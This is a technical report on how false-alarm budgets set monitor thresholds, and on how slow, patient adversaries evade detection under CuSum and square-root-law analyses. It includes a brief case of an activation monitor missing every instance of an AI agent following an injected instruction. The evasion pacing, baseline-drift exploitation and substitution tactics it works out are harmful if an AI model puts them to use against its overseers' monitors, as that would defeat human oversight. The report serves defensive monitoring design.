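# False-alarm budgets and the slow threats that monitors miss

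## How a false-alarm budget sets the alert threshold

A false-alarm budget is the number of false alarms that the people running a monitoring system will accept in a given period. Banks that screen payments for fraud have one, as do security teams that watch company networks, hospitals that monitor patients' vital signs, and companies that monitor their AI systems. In each case, software gives every item a suspicion score and sends the highest-scoring items to a person, because there is far more activity than staff could review. Nearly all of it is harmless, so even a tiny error rate on harmless items creates a long queue. Staff have a fixed number of hours, so they raise the alert threshold, which is the score an item needs before it reaches them. They then miss any harmful activity that scores below the threshold. For example, an employee who copies forty customer records a day for a year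 may never score high enough on any single day, while one who copies the whole database in one night probably will.

In this report, a *monitor* is any system that scores events or actors for suspicion and passes some of them to a reviewer. It raises an alert when a score exceeds the *threshold*, and an alert on harmless activity is a *false alarm*, or false positive. The *base rate* is the share of all events that are harmful. *Recall* is the share of harmful events that the monitor flags, and *precision* is the share of its alerts that concern harmful events. Neither recall nor precision means much alone, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but useless precision.

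A *slow threat* is harm done in many small steps, each of which looks nearly normal by itself. A monitor's *blind region* is the set of harmful behaviours that it detects, at its current threshold, with less than a stated probability. The probability has to be stated because the region where detection is less than 50% likely is much larger than the region where it is nearly impossible.

### From the budget to the threshold

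Suppose a monitor scores N harmless events a day and its reviewers will tolerate B false alarms. The false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless events that set off an alert, can then be at most B/N. The threshold t is the score that only this share of harmless events exceeds:

P(harmless score > t) = B/N

The formula sets the threshold from traffic and staffing, not from harmful events. What those events look like determines only how many of them exceed the threshold.

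Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, give the same rule for network security. If staff can inspect M of the N events in each interval, the detector flags the most anomalous fraction, M/N. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, has the operator pick the threshold that catches the most harm while keeping the false-alarm rate at or below the budget. Lowering the threshold never reduces the harm caught, so the best choice is always the lowest threshold the budget allows.

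Suppose a monitor scores 1,000,000 events a day and its reviewers accept 100 false alarms a day, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. If harmless scores follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), one harmless event in 10,000 scores above 3.72, so the threshold is 3.72. If harmful scores follow the same curve shifted up by d standard deviations, the monitor catches a harmful event with probability Φ(d − 3.72), where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve to the left of x. The table gives this probability for budgets of 10, 100 and 1,000 false alarms a day.

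| Upward shift of harmful events | Caught with 10 false alarms a day (threshold 4.26) | Caught with 100 a day (threshold 3.72) | Caught with 1,000 a day (threshold 3.09) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 10% | 24% | 46% |
| 4 | 40% | 61% | 82% |
| 5 | 77% | 90% | 97% |

At 100 false alarms a day, the monitor is more likely than not to miss any event with a shift below 3.72 standard deviations. It catches events with a shift below about 2.4 less than one time in ten. Ten times as many reviewers would lower the threshold by only about 0.6 standard deviations. The monitor would then catch many more events three or four deviations out, but 98% of events one deviation out would still go unflagged.

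Real detectors show the same trade-off, though their curves are less tidy. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) tests an early-warning model for rare episodes in individual financial securities. The model warned of 11.5% of episodes with a budget of half a false alert per security per year, 24.1% with a budget of one, and 42.5% with a budget of two.

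A false-alarm rate is hard to judge until it is converted into alarms per day. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, does this for industrial plants. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes about 2,880 a day, so a rate of 0.1% produces roughly three false alarms a day and a rate of 1% produces about 29. A control room might accept three a day, though Blakely leaves that judgement to each site. At the same 0.1% rate, the million-event monitor would produce 1,000 a day.

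The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as an event. Gao points out that if a monitor has ten independent chances to raise an alarm on a harmless task, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm on that task is 40%. An operator who sets the rate per action but budgets for reviewers per task will go far over budget.

The bell curve is the weakest assumption here. Bridges and colleagues checked a network-traffic detector that modelled normal activity with a bell curve. At a threshold that should have produced two alerts, it produced more than 60, because normal traffic was unusual far more often than the model predicted. An operator of such a monitor has to raise the threshold to stay within budget, which lowers recall for a given shift below the figures in the table.

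The usual remedy is to set the threshold from a sample of past harmless scores instead of a formula for the curve. Gao gives the minimum number of independent harmless cases this requires as ln δ / ln(1 − α), where α is the permitted false-alarm rate and δ the accepted risk that the true rate is higher. If both are 5%, the minimum is 59. For the million-event monitor, with a permitted rate of 1 in 10,000 and the same 5% risk, it is about 30,000. With only that many, the operator would have to set the threshold at the highest score in the sample. The guarantee also fails if later harmless activity differs from the sample. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, fixed thresholds on some simulated company networks and then applied them to seven others. The average stayed close to the budget of ten false alarms a day, but each of the better detectors exceeded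 it on two to four of the seven networks.

Developers often report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) instead. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It averages over every possible threshold, including those that would produce more false alarms than any operator could handle. In the worked example, a shift of two standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.92, which sounds very good, but the monitor catches only 4% of those events at the threshold the false-alarm budget sets.

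Gao reports a monitor with that same AUROC, which reads an AI agent's internal activations and predicts whether the agent will carry out an instruction that an attacker has planted in its inputs. In 38 cases, the agent carried out the instruction at least once in ten attempts. With its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm budget, the monitor caught none of them. Since 5% is a loose budget, the idealised monitor with two bell curves would have caught well over half.

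### How rarity dilutes the alerts

Suppose ten of the million daily events are harmful and all ten have a shift of four. The monitor catches about six, so reviewers get about 106 alerts a day, 100 of them false, and precision is just under 6%. With one harmful event a day instead of ten, recall stays at 61% and precision falls to about 0.6%.

Stefan Axelsson brought this arithmetic to computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, and again a year later in the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, asked what an intrusion detector would have to achieve before its alarms were worth answering. The argument starts from an imaginary site with a couple of dozen users whose computers write 1,000,000 audit records a day. It suffers two intrusions a day, each of which leaves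 traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are harmful and the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Bayes' theorem then gives the precision:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Because intrusions are so rare, precision depends mainly on the false-alarm rate and rather little on recall. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions at that rate, precision falls to 58%.

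Axelsson then grouped the records into 100,000 events of ten records each and assumed that the site's only security officer would tolerate 100 false alarms a day, which is a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. Even at this seemingly strict rate, at most two of 102 alarms would be real, a precision of about 2%, and Axelsson thought that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector's usefulness depends more on suppressing false alarms than on recognising intrusions. Several detectors with published results at the time had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high.

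Axelsson acknowledged that his inputs were guesses. Nobody had then run experiments on how many false alarms security staff tolerate, so he based that part of the argument on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills. He also assumed that an intrusion involves a single event. Someone who uses a stolen account for weeks generates many events, and each gives the monitor another chance to detect the intrusion. Some detectors exploit this by adding up small pieces of evidence over time. These limitations don't change the arithmetic. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, reexamined it for the US Army Research Laboratory and concluded that the problem still applied.

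Some users set a minimum precision instead of a maximum number of false alarms. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of critical-care physicians in South Korea, whose median answer was that at least 28.5% of a warning system's alarms should be real. With 100 false alarms a day, the million-event monitor would have a precision of only 9% even if it caught all ten harmful events. To meet the physicians' minimum, its operators would have to cut the budget to about ten false alarms a day, which would lower recall from 61% to about 40%.

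### Thresholds and alert caps

An *alert cap* is a fixed number of alerts per period, filled from the highest scores down. It fixes the workload and lets the minimum score vary, whereas a threshold does the opposite. In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) favour something close to a cap for security teams, with analysts working down the ranked list until their time runs out, because thresholds set by hand usually produce too many or too few cases.

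A cap on alerts keeps the work manageable, but it also ties the effective threshold to traffic. Suppose the million-event monitor grows to 10,000,000 events a day, with the same ten harmful events and a cap still at roughly 100 alerts. Almost all of those alerts are false, so only about one harmless event in 100,000 can now get into the queue, and the score needed rises from 3.72 to 4.26. Recall falls from 61% to 40% for events with a shift of four, and from 4% to 1% for events with a shift of two. This happens without anyone changing a setting, and the reviewers are as busy as before. If the team had kept the threshold at 3.72 instead, recall would have held, but about 1,000 false alarms would have arrived each day.

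Canale measured this effect in a simulation modelled on Google's published infrastructure. As people and traffic grew tenfold, one detection pipeline limited to ten false alarms a day went from finding 62% of attacks to finding 32%, while computing costs per event barely changed.

A cap also differs from a false-alarm budget in that true alerts count toward it. Ratigan and colleagues define capacity as a limit on true and false alerts together. The difference can be large when one attack generates several alerts. Canale's tuned graph-based method found 71% of attacks within a budget of ten false alarms a day, but a team using graph-based scoring found 46% when it opened only the ten highest-scored cases each day.

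Filling a cap with the highest-scoring alerts also requires waiting for all the scores, which a team trying to stop an attack in progress may not be able to do. If the team takes alerts as they come, early ones crowd out later ones. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate intrusion detectors, replays one such case. Four of a detector's five models flagged two items that belonged to a real attack, but a rolling cap of ten alerts discarded both because earlier alerts had filled the queue. Raising the cap recovered them. In another test from the same audit, a ten-alert cap kept both attack campaigns and a five-alert cap lost both. These cases show what can happen but don't establish a general failure rate.

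Bridges and colleagues propose a compromise for live systems. Their method re-estimates the traffic every minute and sets the threshold so that the expected number of alerts stays at a level the staff can handle. This limit holds only on average, so a burst of truly odd activity can still exceed it.

Bridges and colleagues tested their method on synthetic network data with about 2,500 detectors and a target of one alert a minute. A conventional statistical cut-off (the 0.3% most unusual scores) gave about 14 alerts a minute, a fixed threshold calculated from the target gave 0.64, and the adjusting threshold gave 0.43. The share of records flagged in the attack recording also fell, from 7.6% with the conventional cut-off to 0.4% with the fixed threshold and 0.2% with the adjusting one, although the attacker's noisy opening scan still produced nearly 50 alerts under the adjusting threshold.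 They also warn that an attacker who can flood the network with traffic can drive the threshold up at the moment of the attack, and they suggest a separate detector on traffic volume to catch that.

### Why budgets exist

The most obvious reason to limit false alarms is the time it takes to review them. If a reviewer needs five minutes per alert, the 106 daily alerts in the example take nearly nine hours, a full day's work for one person. A budget of 1,000 false alarms a day would require about 84 hours of review each day and a staff of ten or more, but would catch roughly two more harmful events.

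False alarms also affect the people being monitored. A fraud alert, for example, can delay an honest customer's payment. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) explains that when a bank's threshold is too low for the day's conditions, more customers than necessary get alerts about legitimate payments. The system then has more alerts than it can process and drops some, including alerts about real fraud. The dropped alerts can amount to well over 30% of capacity. A threshold that is too low can therefore miss fraud, as one that is too high does, but later in the process and less visibly.

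Attention is the hardest reason to quantify. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when targets fell from 50% of images to 1%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, and the effect has been hard to reduce. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that the share of targets in real cancer and baggage screening is well below 1%.

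Fatigue adds to the problem of rarity. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* reports that an experienced, motivated analyst's ability to spot threats can begin to decline in under 20 minutes. It also describes attackers who flood a security team with innocuous signals to cause this decline. When a detection rule keeps producing noise, analysts tend to narrow it so that it no longer alerts in the circumstance that causes the noise. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) regard this habit as reasonable in each individual case.

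The 61% in the worked example is therefore an upper limit on the harm caught, because it counts every harmful event that reaches a reviewer, including those the reviewer dismisses. A reviewer who sees six real alerts among a hundred false ones will dismiss some of the six, and a larger budget may well make this worse by lowering precision further. A smaller budget can therefore catch more harm in practice than a larger one.

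It can also be the right choice based only on the damage each kind of error does. If a missed harmful event does C times as much damage as a false alarm, an alert is worth raising whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + C). *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) works through a case in which a false alert wastes a minute and a missed intrusion causes ten minutes of downtime. This rule puts the threshold at 1 in 11, or about 9%. The paper's threshold is 0.91 because its formula also includes a base rate of 1%. That higher threshold is correct for a score that ignores how rare intrusions are. Applying it to a probability that already reflects their rarity would count the rarity twice and miss far too many intrusions.

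By the same reasoning, setting the threshold at 3.72, where reviewers get 100 false alarms, makes sense if a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. At a score of exactly 3.72, a given harmful event with a shift of four is about 970 times as likely to appear as a given harmless one, but harmless events are 100,000 times as common, so about one event in a hundred at that score is harmful. An operator who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should hire more reviewers, and one who thinks it is 20 times as bad is already reviewing too many alerts.

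Fainter events take many more reviews to catch. If the ten harmful events had a shift of one, lowering the threshold slightly from 3.72 would add around 4,000 reviews for each extra event caught. It is sensible to forgo those reviews when each event does a little damage and is unrelated to the others. They are easier to justify if one person is behind hundreds of the events, because the harm from continuing to miss that person is the total loss over the whole period.

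## What theory says a patient adversary can achieve

The harm a person does before the first alert depends on how much they do each day and how many days pass before that alert. Statisticians have worked out the total for an adversary who knows how the monitor works and picks the pace that does the most harm overall.

Suppose a firm scores each of its 10,000 employees once a day on how many customer records they opened, and its reviewers accept one false alarm a day in total. Each innocent employee then sets off a false alarm about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years. This interval is the *mean time between false alarms*, γ (gamma). Suppose an innocent employee's daily count varies around a known normal level with a standard deviation of 40 records. Copying 40 extra records a day shifts an employee's score by one standard deviation, and copying four extra shifts it by 0.1 standard deviations.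 This shift is μ (mu).

The *detection delay* is the average time from the start of the harm to the first alert. Damage is the shift multiplied by the delay, so in this example damage of 10 means 400 stolen records. The calculation assumes that reviewers end the theft at the first alert.

### A monitor that judges each day alone

A monitor without memory compares each day's score with a fixed threshold. With one false alarm per 10,000 scores, the threshold is 3.72, as it was for the million-event monitor. An employee who takes 160 extra records a day raises the daily score by four and has a 61% chance of setting off an alert each day. The alert comes after 1.6 days on average, by which time the employee has taken about 260 extra records.

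A slower thief can steal far more. At 40 records a day, the daily chance of an alert is only 0.33%, so the average delay before detection is 305 days and the thief gets about 12,000 records. The most damaging pace is about 11 records a day, a shift of 0.27. The average delay is then more than 3,500 days, and the thief gets about 38,000 records, or damage of 960.

A thief who slows down even more steals fewer records in total. The monitor flags even an honest employee about once in 10,000 days, so stealing more slowly can't delay detection much beyond that. A thief who takes two records every five days is flagged after about 9,600 days, with fewer than 4,000 records.

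### How CuSum adds up evidence

A monitor with memory can catch the slower thieves much sooner. The standard method is *CuSum*, short for cumulative sum, which *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, traces to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page. It keeps one running total for each employee and updates it every day:

1. Take the day's score x, measured in standard deviations above the employee's normal level.
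2. Convert it to evidence, μx − μ²/2. This is the logarithm of how much likelier the score is under theft than under innocence.
3. Add the evidence to the running total, and if the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alert when the total reaches a limit, h.

If the monitor looks for a shift of one, each day adds x − 0.5 to a running total that can't fall below zero. Scores of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9, −0.3 and 1.8 take the total to 0, 0.9, 1.3, 0.5 and 1.8. None of these scores is unusual alone. An innocent employee's total drifts down by 0.5 a day on average and keeps returning to zero, while the total of someone stealing 40 records a day drifts up by 0.5.

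The reset matters because no one knows in advance when a theft will begin. Without it, an employee who had been honest for ten years would have a large negative total, and a new theft would have to cancel all of it before triggering an alert.

According to the tutorial *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Page arrived at CuSum heuristically, and the proofs that it works well came later. Lorden's *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971) set out the problem that most later work uses, which is to find the detector with the shortest average delay in the worst case among all those whose mean time between false alarms is at least γ. For CuSum, the worst case is a theft that begins when the running total is at zero.

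Lorden showed that CuSum approaches the best possible delay as γ grows. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that it is exactly optimal when the scores are independent and the detector knows their distribution before and after the change, meaning that no other way of processing the same scores has a shorter worst-case delay for the same γ. This makes CuSum a useful benchmark, because damage that gets past a correctly tuned CuSum would also get past a more elaborate detector using the same data.

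### The most damaging pace against CuSum

Lorden's analysis holds the shift fixed while γ grows. The delay is then about 2 ln γ / μ², which increases so slowly with γ that a strict false-alarm budget adds little to it. For a theft of 40 records a day, going from γ = 10,000 to γ = 100,000 cuts false alarms by a factor of ten and adds fewer than five days to the delay.

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, dropped the assumption of a fixed shift. Their adversary knows γ and chooses a smaller shift when γ is larger. They model the scores as a continuous random path (Brownian motion) whose average slope changes when the attack begins. For this model, exact formulas already existed:

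mean time between false alarms = (2/μ²)(e^h − h − 1)

detection delay = (2/μ²)(e^−h + h − 1)

To use them, one sets the first expression equal to γ, solves for h, and substitutes that h into the second. Moustakides (2004), in *Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure in Continuous Time*, derives the same two functions of h for a wider class of processes.

When h is large, e^h dominates the first formula and h dominates the second. Raising the limit slightly therefore prevents many false alarms and delays detection only a little. When h is small, both expressions in brackets are close to h²/2, so the delay is nearly the same as the time between false alarms, and the monitor flags a thief hardly sooner than an honest employee.

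Ramtin and colleagues found that the outcome depends on γμ² as γ grows:

- If γμ² grows without limit, the delay is about (2/μ²) ln(γμ²), which becomes a vanishing share of γ.
- If γμ² settles at a constant, the delay is a fixed share of γ. For a constant of 1, the share is 56%.
- If γμ² shrinks to zero, the delay approaches γ itself.

They call an adversary covert when the detection delay grows in proportion to γ, which happens whenever the shift is of order 1/√γ or smaller. The monitor does eventually raise an alert, but making it stricter about false alarms gives the adversary proportionally more time before then.

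Under the exact formulas, damage is greatest when the shift is about 3.3/√γ, and the damage there is about 0.77√γ. For γ = 10,000, that means a shift of 0.033, a delay of about 2,330 days and damage of 77.

The table compares CuSum, tuned to each shift in turn, with the monitor that judges each day alone. Both have γ = 10,000.

| Shift (μ) | Extra records a day | Delay in days, each day judged alone | Damage | Delay in days, CuSum | Damage |
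|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 305 | 305 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 3,180 | 955 | 114 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 6,760 | 676 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.03 | 1.2 | 8,880 | 267 | 2,556 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 9,610 | 96 | 5,637 | 56 |
| 0.001 | 0.04 | 9,960 | 10 | 9,365 | 9 |

Adding memory cuts the worst damage by a factor of about twelve, from 960 to 77, or from about 38,000 stolen records to about 3,100. Memory helps most with moderately slow theft. At four records a day, CuSum is eleven times as fast as the monitor without memory, but at one record every 25 days the two are almost equally useless.

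CuSum's advantage grows with γ, because the worst damage is almost proportional to γ against the memoryless monitor but proportional to √γ against CuSum. By the same calculation, CuSum reduces the worst damage about fivefold at γ = 1,000 and about a hundredfold at γ = 1,000,000. Operators with the tightest false-alarm budgets therefore have the most to gain from adding up evidence.

They also find it hardest to reduce the remaining damage. Halving it means accepting four times as many false alarms. The firm could instead halve the random variation in the scores, for example by comparing each employee with colleagues who have the same workload that day. A given theft is then twice as many standard deviations above normal, and the number of records stolen at the worst pace falls by half with no extra reviews.

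Even the 2,330-day figure overstates how useful the monitor is. By the time CuSum flags the one employee stealing at the worst pace, reviewers will have handled about 2,330 false alarms on innocent colleagues. On a given day, the thief is only about four times as likely to trigger an alert as any one of those colleagues, so a reviewer has little reason to treat the thief's alert differently.

### From continuous monitoring to daily scores

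The two formulas are exact only if evidence arrives continuously. A daily score can push the running total well past the limit in one jump, which statisticians call overshoot. No general exact formula exists for that case, so textbooks use the same two formulas as approximations.

*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) proves that these approximations become exact as the shift shrinks to zero, provided that the overshoot also vanishes. It shows that the overshoot does vanish when scores follow a bell curve or an exponential distribution. The worst shifts are tiny, so the approximations are good for them, but the row for a shift of one is less certain.

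The discrete-time paper also replaces the shift with a more general quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average evidence that one score provides. For a bell curve shifted by μ, it is μ²/2. The same three outcomes then depend on γ times the divergence. For exponential scores, an adversary is covert if the relative change in the rate is of order 1/√γ or less, which is around 1% or less for γ = 10,000.

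An adversary could also make behaviour more variable without changing its average, as a radio transmitter does when it adds power to background noise. The peak damage, measured as total added power, is again of order √γ.

In the 2025 paper, Ramtin and colleagues wrote that h approaches 1 as γμ² shrinks to zero, but their own formula for h gives 0 in that case. The 2026 version corrects the limit to 0. The correction doesn't change the delays or the damage.

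### Why evidence grows with the square of the shift

A smaller shift μ produces fewer extra high scores, and each high score is weaker evidence of theft. Both effects are proportional to μ, so the average evidence per day is proportional to μ². Halving the pace of a theft therefore halves the daily harm but cuts the daily evidence to a quarter.

That is why an adversary can do more damage by going slower. The monitor needs time proportional to 1/μ² to accumulate a given amount of evidence, and in that time the adversary does damage proportional to 1/μ. Damage would increase without limit as the pace fell, except that an alert comes after about γ days whatever the adversary does, so damage can't be much more than μγ. The two bounds, 1/μ and μγ, are equal when μ is about 1/√γ, and both are then about √γ.

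The same reasoning appears in covert communication, where a sender tries to transmit a message by radio without a warden noticing the transmission. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved a limit now called the *square-root law*. In n uses of a noisy channel, the sender can get a number of bits proportional to √n to the receiver while keeping the warden's detector almost as bad as guessing. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, then as n grows, either the warden will almost certainly detect the transmission or the sender will fail to get the message across reliably.

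Bash and colleagues measure how close the warden is to guessing by adding the probability of a false alarm to the probability of missing a real transmission. A warden who guesses at random has a sum of 1. The sender can keep the sum above 1 − ε for any small ε by making the signal faint enough. The proof assumes that the sender and receiver share a secret beforehand and that the sender knows a lower bound on the noise at the warden's receiver.

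The central step is to calculate how much evidence a faint signal gives the warden. Average evidence is at its minimum, zero, when there is no signal, so for faint signals it grows roughly as the square of the signal's power. Over n uses of the channel, total evidence is proportional to n times the power squared. To keep that total constant as n grows, the sender must reduce the power in proportion to 1/√n, and n uses at that power carry about √n bits.

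The employee example follows the same arithmetic. Over 400 days, the standard deviation of an innocent employee's total is 40 × √400, or 800 records. A thief who takes two records a day raises the total by 800, or one standard deviation. A monitor set to a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period catches this theft 26% of the time. To get 1,600 records, the thief could take four a day over the same 400 days and face a 64% chance of detection, or take one a day for 1,600 days and keep the chance at 26%.

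Later researchers have extended the law beyond the original radio channel. *First- and Second-Order Bounds for Covert Communication Over AWGN Channels* (2023) lists versions for fading, optical and quantum channels, and for networks with many users. Unlike the monitoring problem, the original theorem lets the warden know when a transmission would take place. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2014) removed that assumption in *Covert Communication Gains from Adversary's Ignorance of Transmission Time*, and Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015) report in *Hiding Information in Noise* that the sender can then transmit more. CuSum also has to work without a known start time, and the delays in the table already account for this.

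### When the monitor looks for the wrong shift

The table's CuSum columns assume that the monitor knows how much the thief takes each day. A real monitor has to look for a shift of some chosen size, and that size may be wrong. *Nearly second-order asymptotic optimality of sequential change-point detection with one-sample updates* (2017) warns that CuSum can perform much worse when the assumed shift is far from the true one.

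The formulas can be adapted to measure this. If the monitor looks for a shift a and the true shift is μ, let k = 2μ/a − 1. The delay is then

(2/(a²k²))(e^−kh + kh − 1)

For γ = 10,000, a CuSum tuned to detect a theft of 40 records a day allows a maximum damage of about 290, which occurs when the thief takes about three records a day. That is nearly four times what a correctly tuned CuSum allows, but less than a third of what the memoryless monitor allows.

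Tuning a CuSum to a very small shift is safer. A CuSum tuned to 0.03 limits damage to at most about 77 at any constant pace, so the operator doesn't need to know which pace the adversary will choose. However, it catches obvious theft more slowly. It takes 68 days to flag someone copying 40 records a day, compared with 15 for a CuSum designed for that pace, so the thief gets about 2,700 records instead of 600.

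A firm could run two CuSums and give each half of the false-alarm budget. The one tuned to large thefts would take about 16 days to flag a theft of 40 records a day, and the one tuned to small thefts would keep the worst damage below about 110. Splitting the budget slows the large-theft detector by only a day or so, because its delay depends on the logarithm of γ. The split affects the small-theft detector more, because the damage it allows depends on √γ.

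Statisticians often use a *generalised likelihood ratio* test, which estimates the shift from the data and then measures the evidence for that estimate. For any fixed shift, its delay approaches that of a correctly tuned CuSum as γ grows, according to *Quickest Change Detection for Multiple Data Streams Using the James-Stein Estimator* (2024). This guarantee doesn't cover an adversary who slows down as γ grows. The test also has to go back over old data at every step.

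Many versions look only at a recent window to reduce computation. *Quickest Change Detection with Post-Change Density Estimation* (2023) describes one such test that still matches the best delay to a first approximation, again for a fixed shift. The length of the window matters greatly against a patient adversary. Over 90 days, a shift of 0.03 raises an employee's total by only 0.28 standard deviations, and no test using only those 90 days can reliably distinguish that from chance.

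### When normal behaviour drifts

The assumption that innocent behaviour stays constant is harder to defend. Employees change roles and take over each other's customers. Suppose an innocent employee's normal count rises by four records a day, a shift of 0.1, and the monitor keeps using the old baseline. A CuSum designed to detect that shift will flag the employee after about 605 days on average instead of 10,000. If this happened to everyone, the firm would get about 16 times its budgeted number of false alarms.

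Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, observed that most researchers fix the false-alarm rate for one known pattern of normal behaviour and then try to shorten the detection delay. Mei studied the reverse problem, in which the operator fixes an acceptable delay for a given kind of change and tries to minimise false alarms. This suits an operator who knows which change to catch but is unsure what normal behaviour looks like.

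In covert communication, uncertainty about the noise removes the square-root limit. Bash and colleagues explain in *Hiding Information in Noise* that if the noise power fluctuates randomly, the warden has no constant baseline, and the sender can covertly transmit a number of bits proportional to n instead of √n. This holds even if the warden knows the maximum noise power. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) cites similar results for wardens who are unsure of the noise level or the properties of their channel.

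Similarly, if the firm's innocent employees often spend long periods four records a day above their recorded baselines, and reviewers have learned to accept this, a thief can take four records a day indefinitely. Over 10,000 days, the damage comes to 1,000, compared with 77 for the worst constant theft against a stable baseline.

The usual remedy for drift is to keep updating the baseline, but this creates a different weakness. Suppose the monitor moves each employee's baseline one-thirtieth of the way toward the latest count every day. A thief who suddenly starts taking 40 records a day stands out at first, but after a few months the baseline has risen by nearly 40 records a day and the theft looks normal.

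A patient thief can avoid even the initial exposure by increasing the theft by one record a day every 25 days. The baseline stays only about 1.2 records behind, so the shift the monitor measures never exceeds about 0.03. After 1,000 days the thief is taking 40 records a day and has about 20,000 in total. By then, a monitor that checks each day separately has an 11% chance of having raised an alert, compared with 10% for an innocent employee. With a fixed baseline, the chance would be 62%.

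The theft still leaves evidence in the baseline. After a year, the baseline is about 15 records a day higher than it was, roughly twice the random variation in a comparison between two such baselines. The firm could keep old baselines and monitor how far each employee has moved from them. This check would also flag people who had changed jobs, so it would need its own share of the false-alarm budget and a way to confirm legitimate changes, such as personnel records.

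### When harm does not follow the shift

The √γ result depends on harm being proportional to the shift. In the discrete-time paper, Ramtin and colleagues model harm per step as the divergence raised to a power ρ between 0 and 1. Harm is proportional to the shift when ρ = 1/2. The greatest damage is of order γ^(1−ρ), so smaller values of ρ favour the adversary. If ρ = 1/4, harm grows with the square root of the shift, and the greatest damage is of order γ^(3/4). For γ = 10,000, that is 1,000, compared with 100 when ρ = 1/2, ignoring constant factors.

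This could describe a spy who takes the most valuable records first. The first extra record each day does a lot of harm and the fortieth adds little, so slowing down reduces the harm by less than it would in the model with proportional harm.

Patience stops helping an attacker if harm, like evidence, accumulates at a rate proportional to the square of the shift. The total harm before detection is then proportional to the CuSum delay in the table times μ², which is about 15 for a shift of 1, 6 for a shift of 0.1 and 2 for a shift of 0.03, so the fastest theft does the most harm. Some harms also have a minimum size. An attacker who needs a whole database at once, or before a deadline, can't spread the theft over six years.

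Harm may also cause no shift at all. An employee who normally opens 200 records a day could open 160 for work and 40 to steal. The count stays at 200, so no monitor that uses only the count can distinguish this employee from an honest one. *Hiding Information in Noise*, by Bash and colleagues, describes a similar loophole for messages hidden in digital files. A sender who can replace parts of a file, and can learn what ordinary files look like, can produce altered files that match them statistically. The amount of hidden information can then grow in proportion to the size of the file. To catch substitution, a monitor needs data on a different feature, such as whether each record belonged to a customer the employee was serving.

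### How much the adversary needs to know

Ramtin and colleagues assume that the adversary knows γ. Few firms publish their false-alarm budgets, but a rough guess is enough. With γ = 10,000, damage stays between 56 and 77 for every shift from 0.01 to 0.1. An adversary whose guess is wrong by a factor of nine in either direction still does more than 70% of the maximum damage. Keeping the budget secret therefore protects the firm very little. An adversary might estimate it well enough from the number of staff and the size of the review team.

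The adversary in these models also keeps to one pace until caught. Ramtin and colleagues mention their earlier 2024 paper, in which the attack varies over time and the adversary does not know γ. A real adversary could also stop early, take a break, or leave with the records before the average detection delay has passed. Moustakides notes that CuSum is not necessarily optimal when behaviour returns to normal after a limited time, because the proof relies on the change persisting. An operator who expects short campaigns would do better to estimate the chance of an alert before the campaign ends, and to plot the worst undetected damage separately for each campaign length.

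## Controlled tests of detectors under a limited number of alerts

In a controlled test, researchers run or simulate an attack, label every event that belongs to it, and count how much of it a detector finds for a given number of false alarms. The labels let them measure recall, which operators of live monitors can rarely do. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 alerts from a Microsoft detection agent and judged about 80% of them correct. That figure measures the agent's precision but not its recall, because nobody graded the attacks that set off no alert.

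Controlled tests are less realistic than live data because they contain too many attacks and are short. Canale's simulated company has 200 staff and about 35 attacks a day, and a typical run lasts 36 hours or two days. The extra attacks make precision look better than it would be in practice, but they affect recall at a fixed false-alarm rate much less. Short recordings are the bigger problem for slow threats, because a theft that takes two years can't appear in a two-day test.

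### Risk-based alerting

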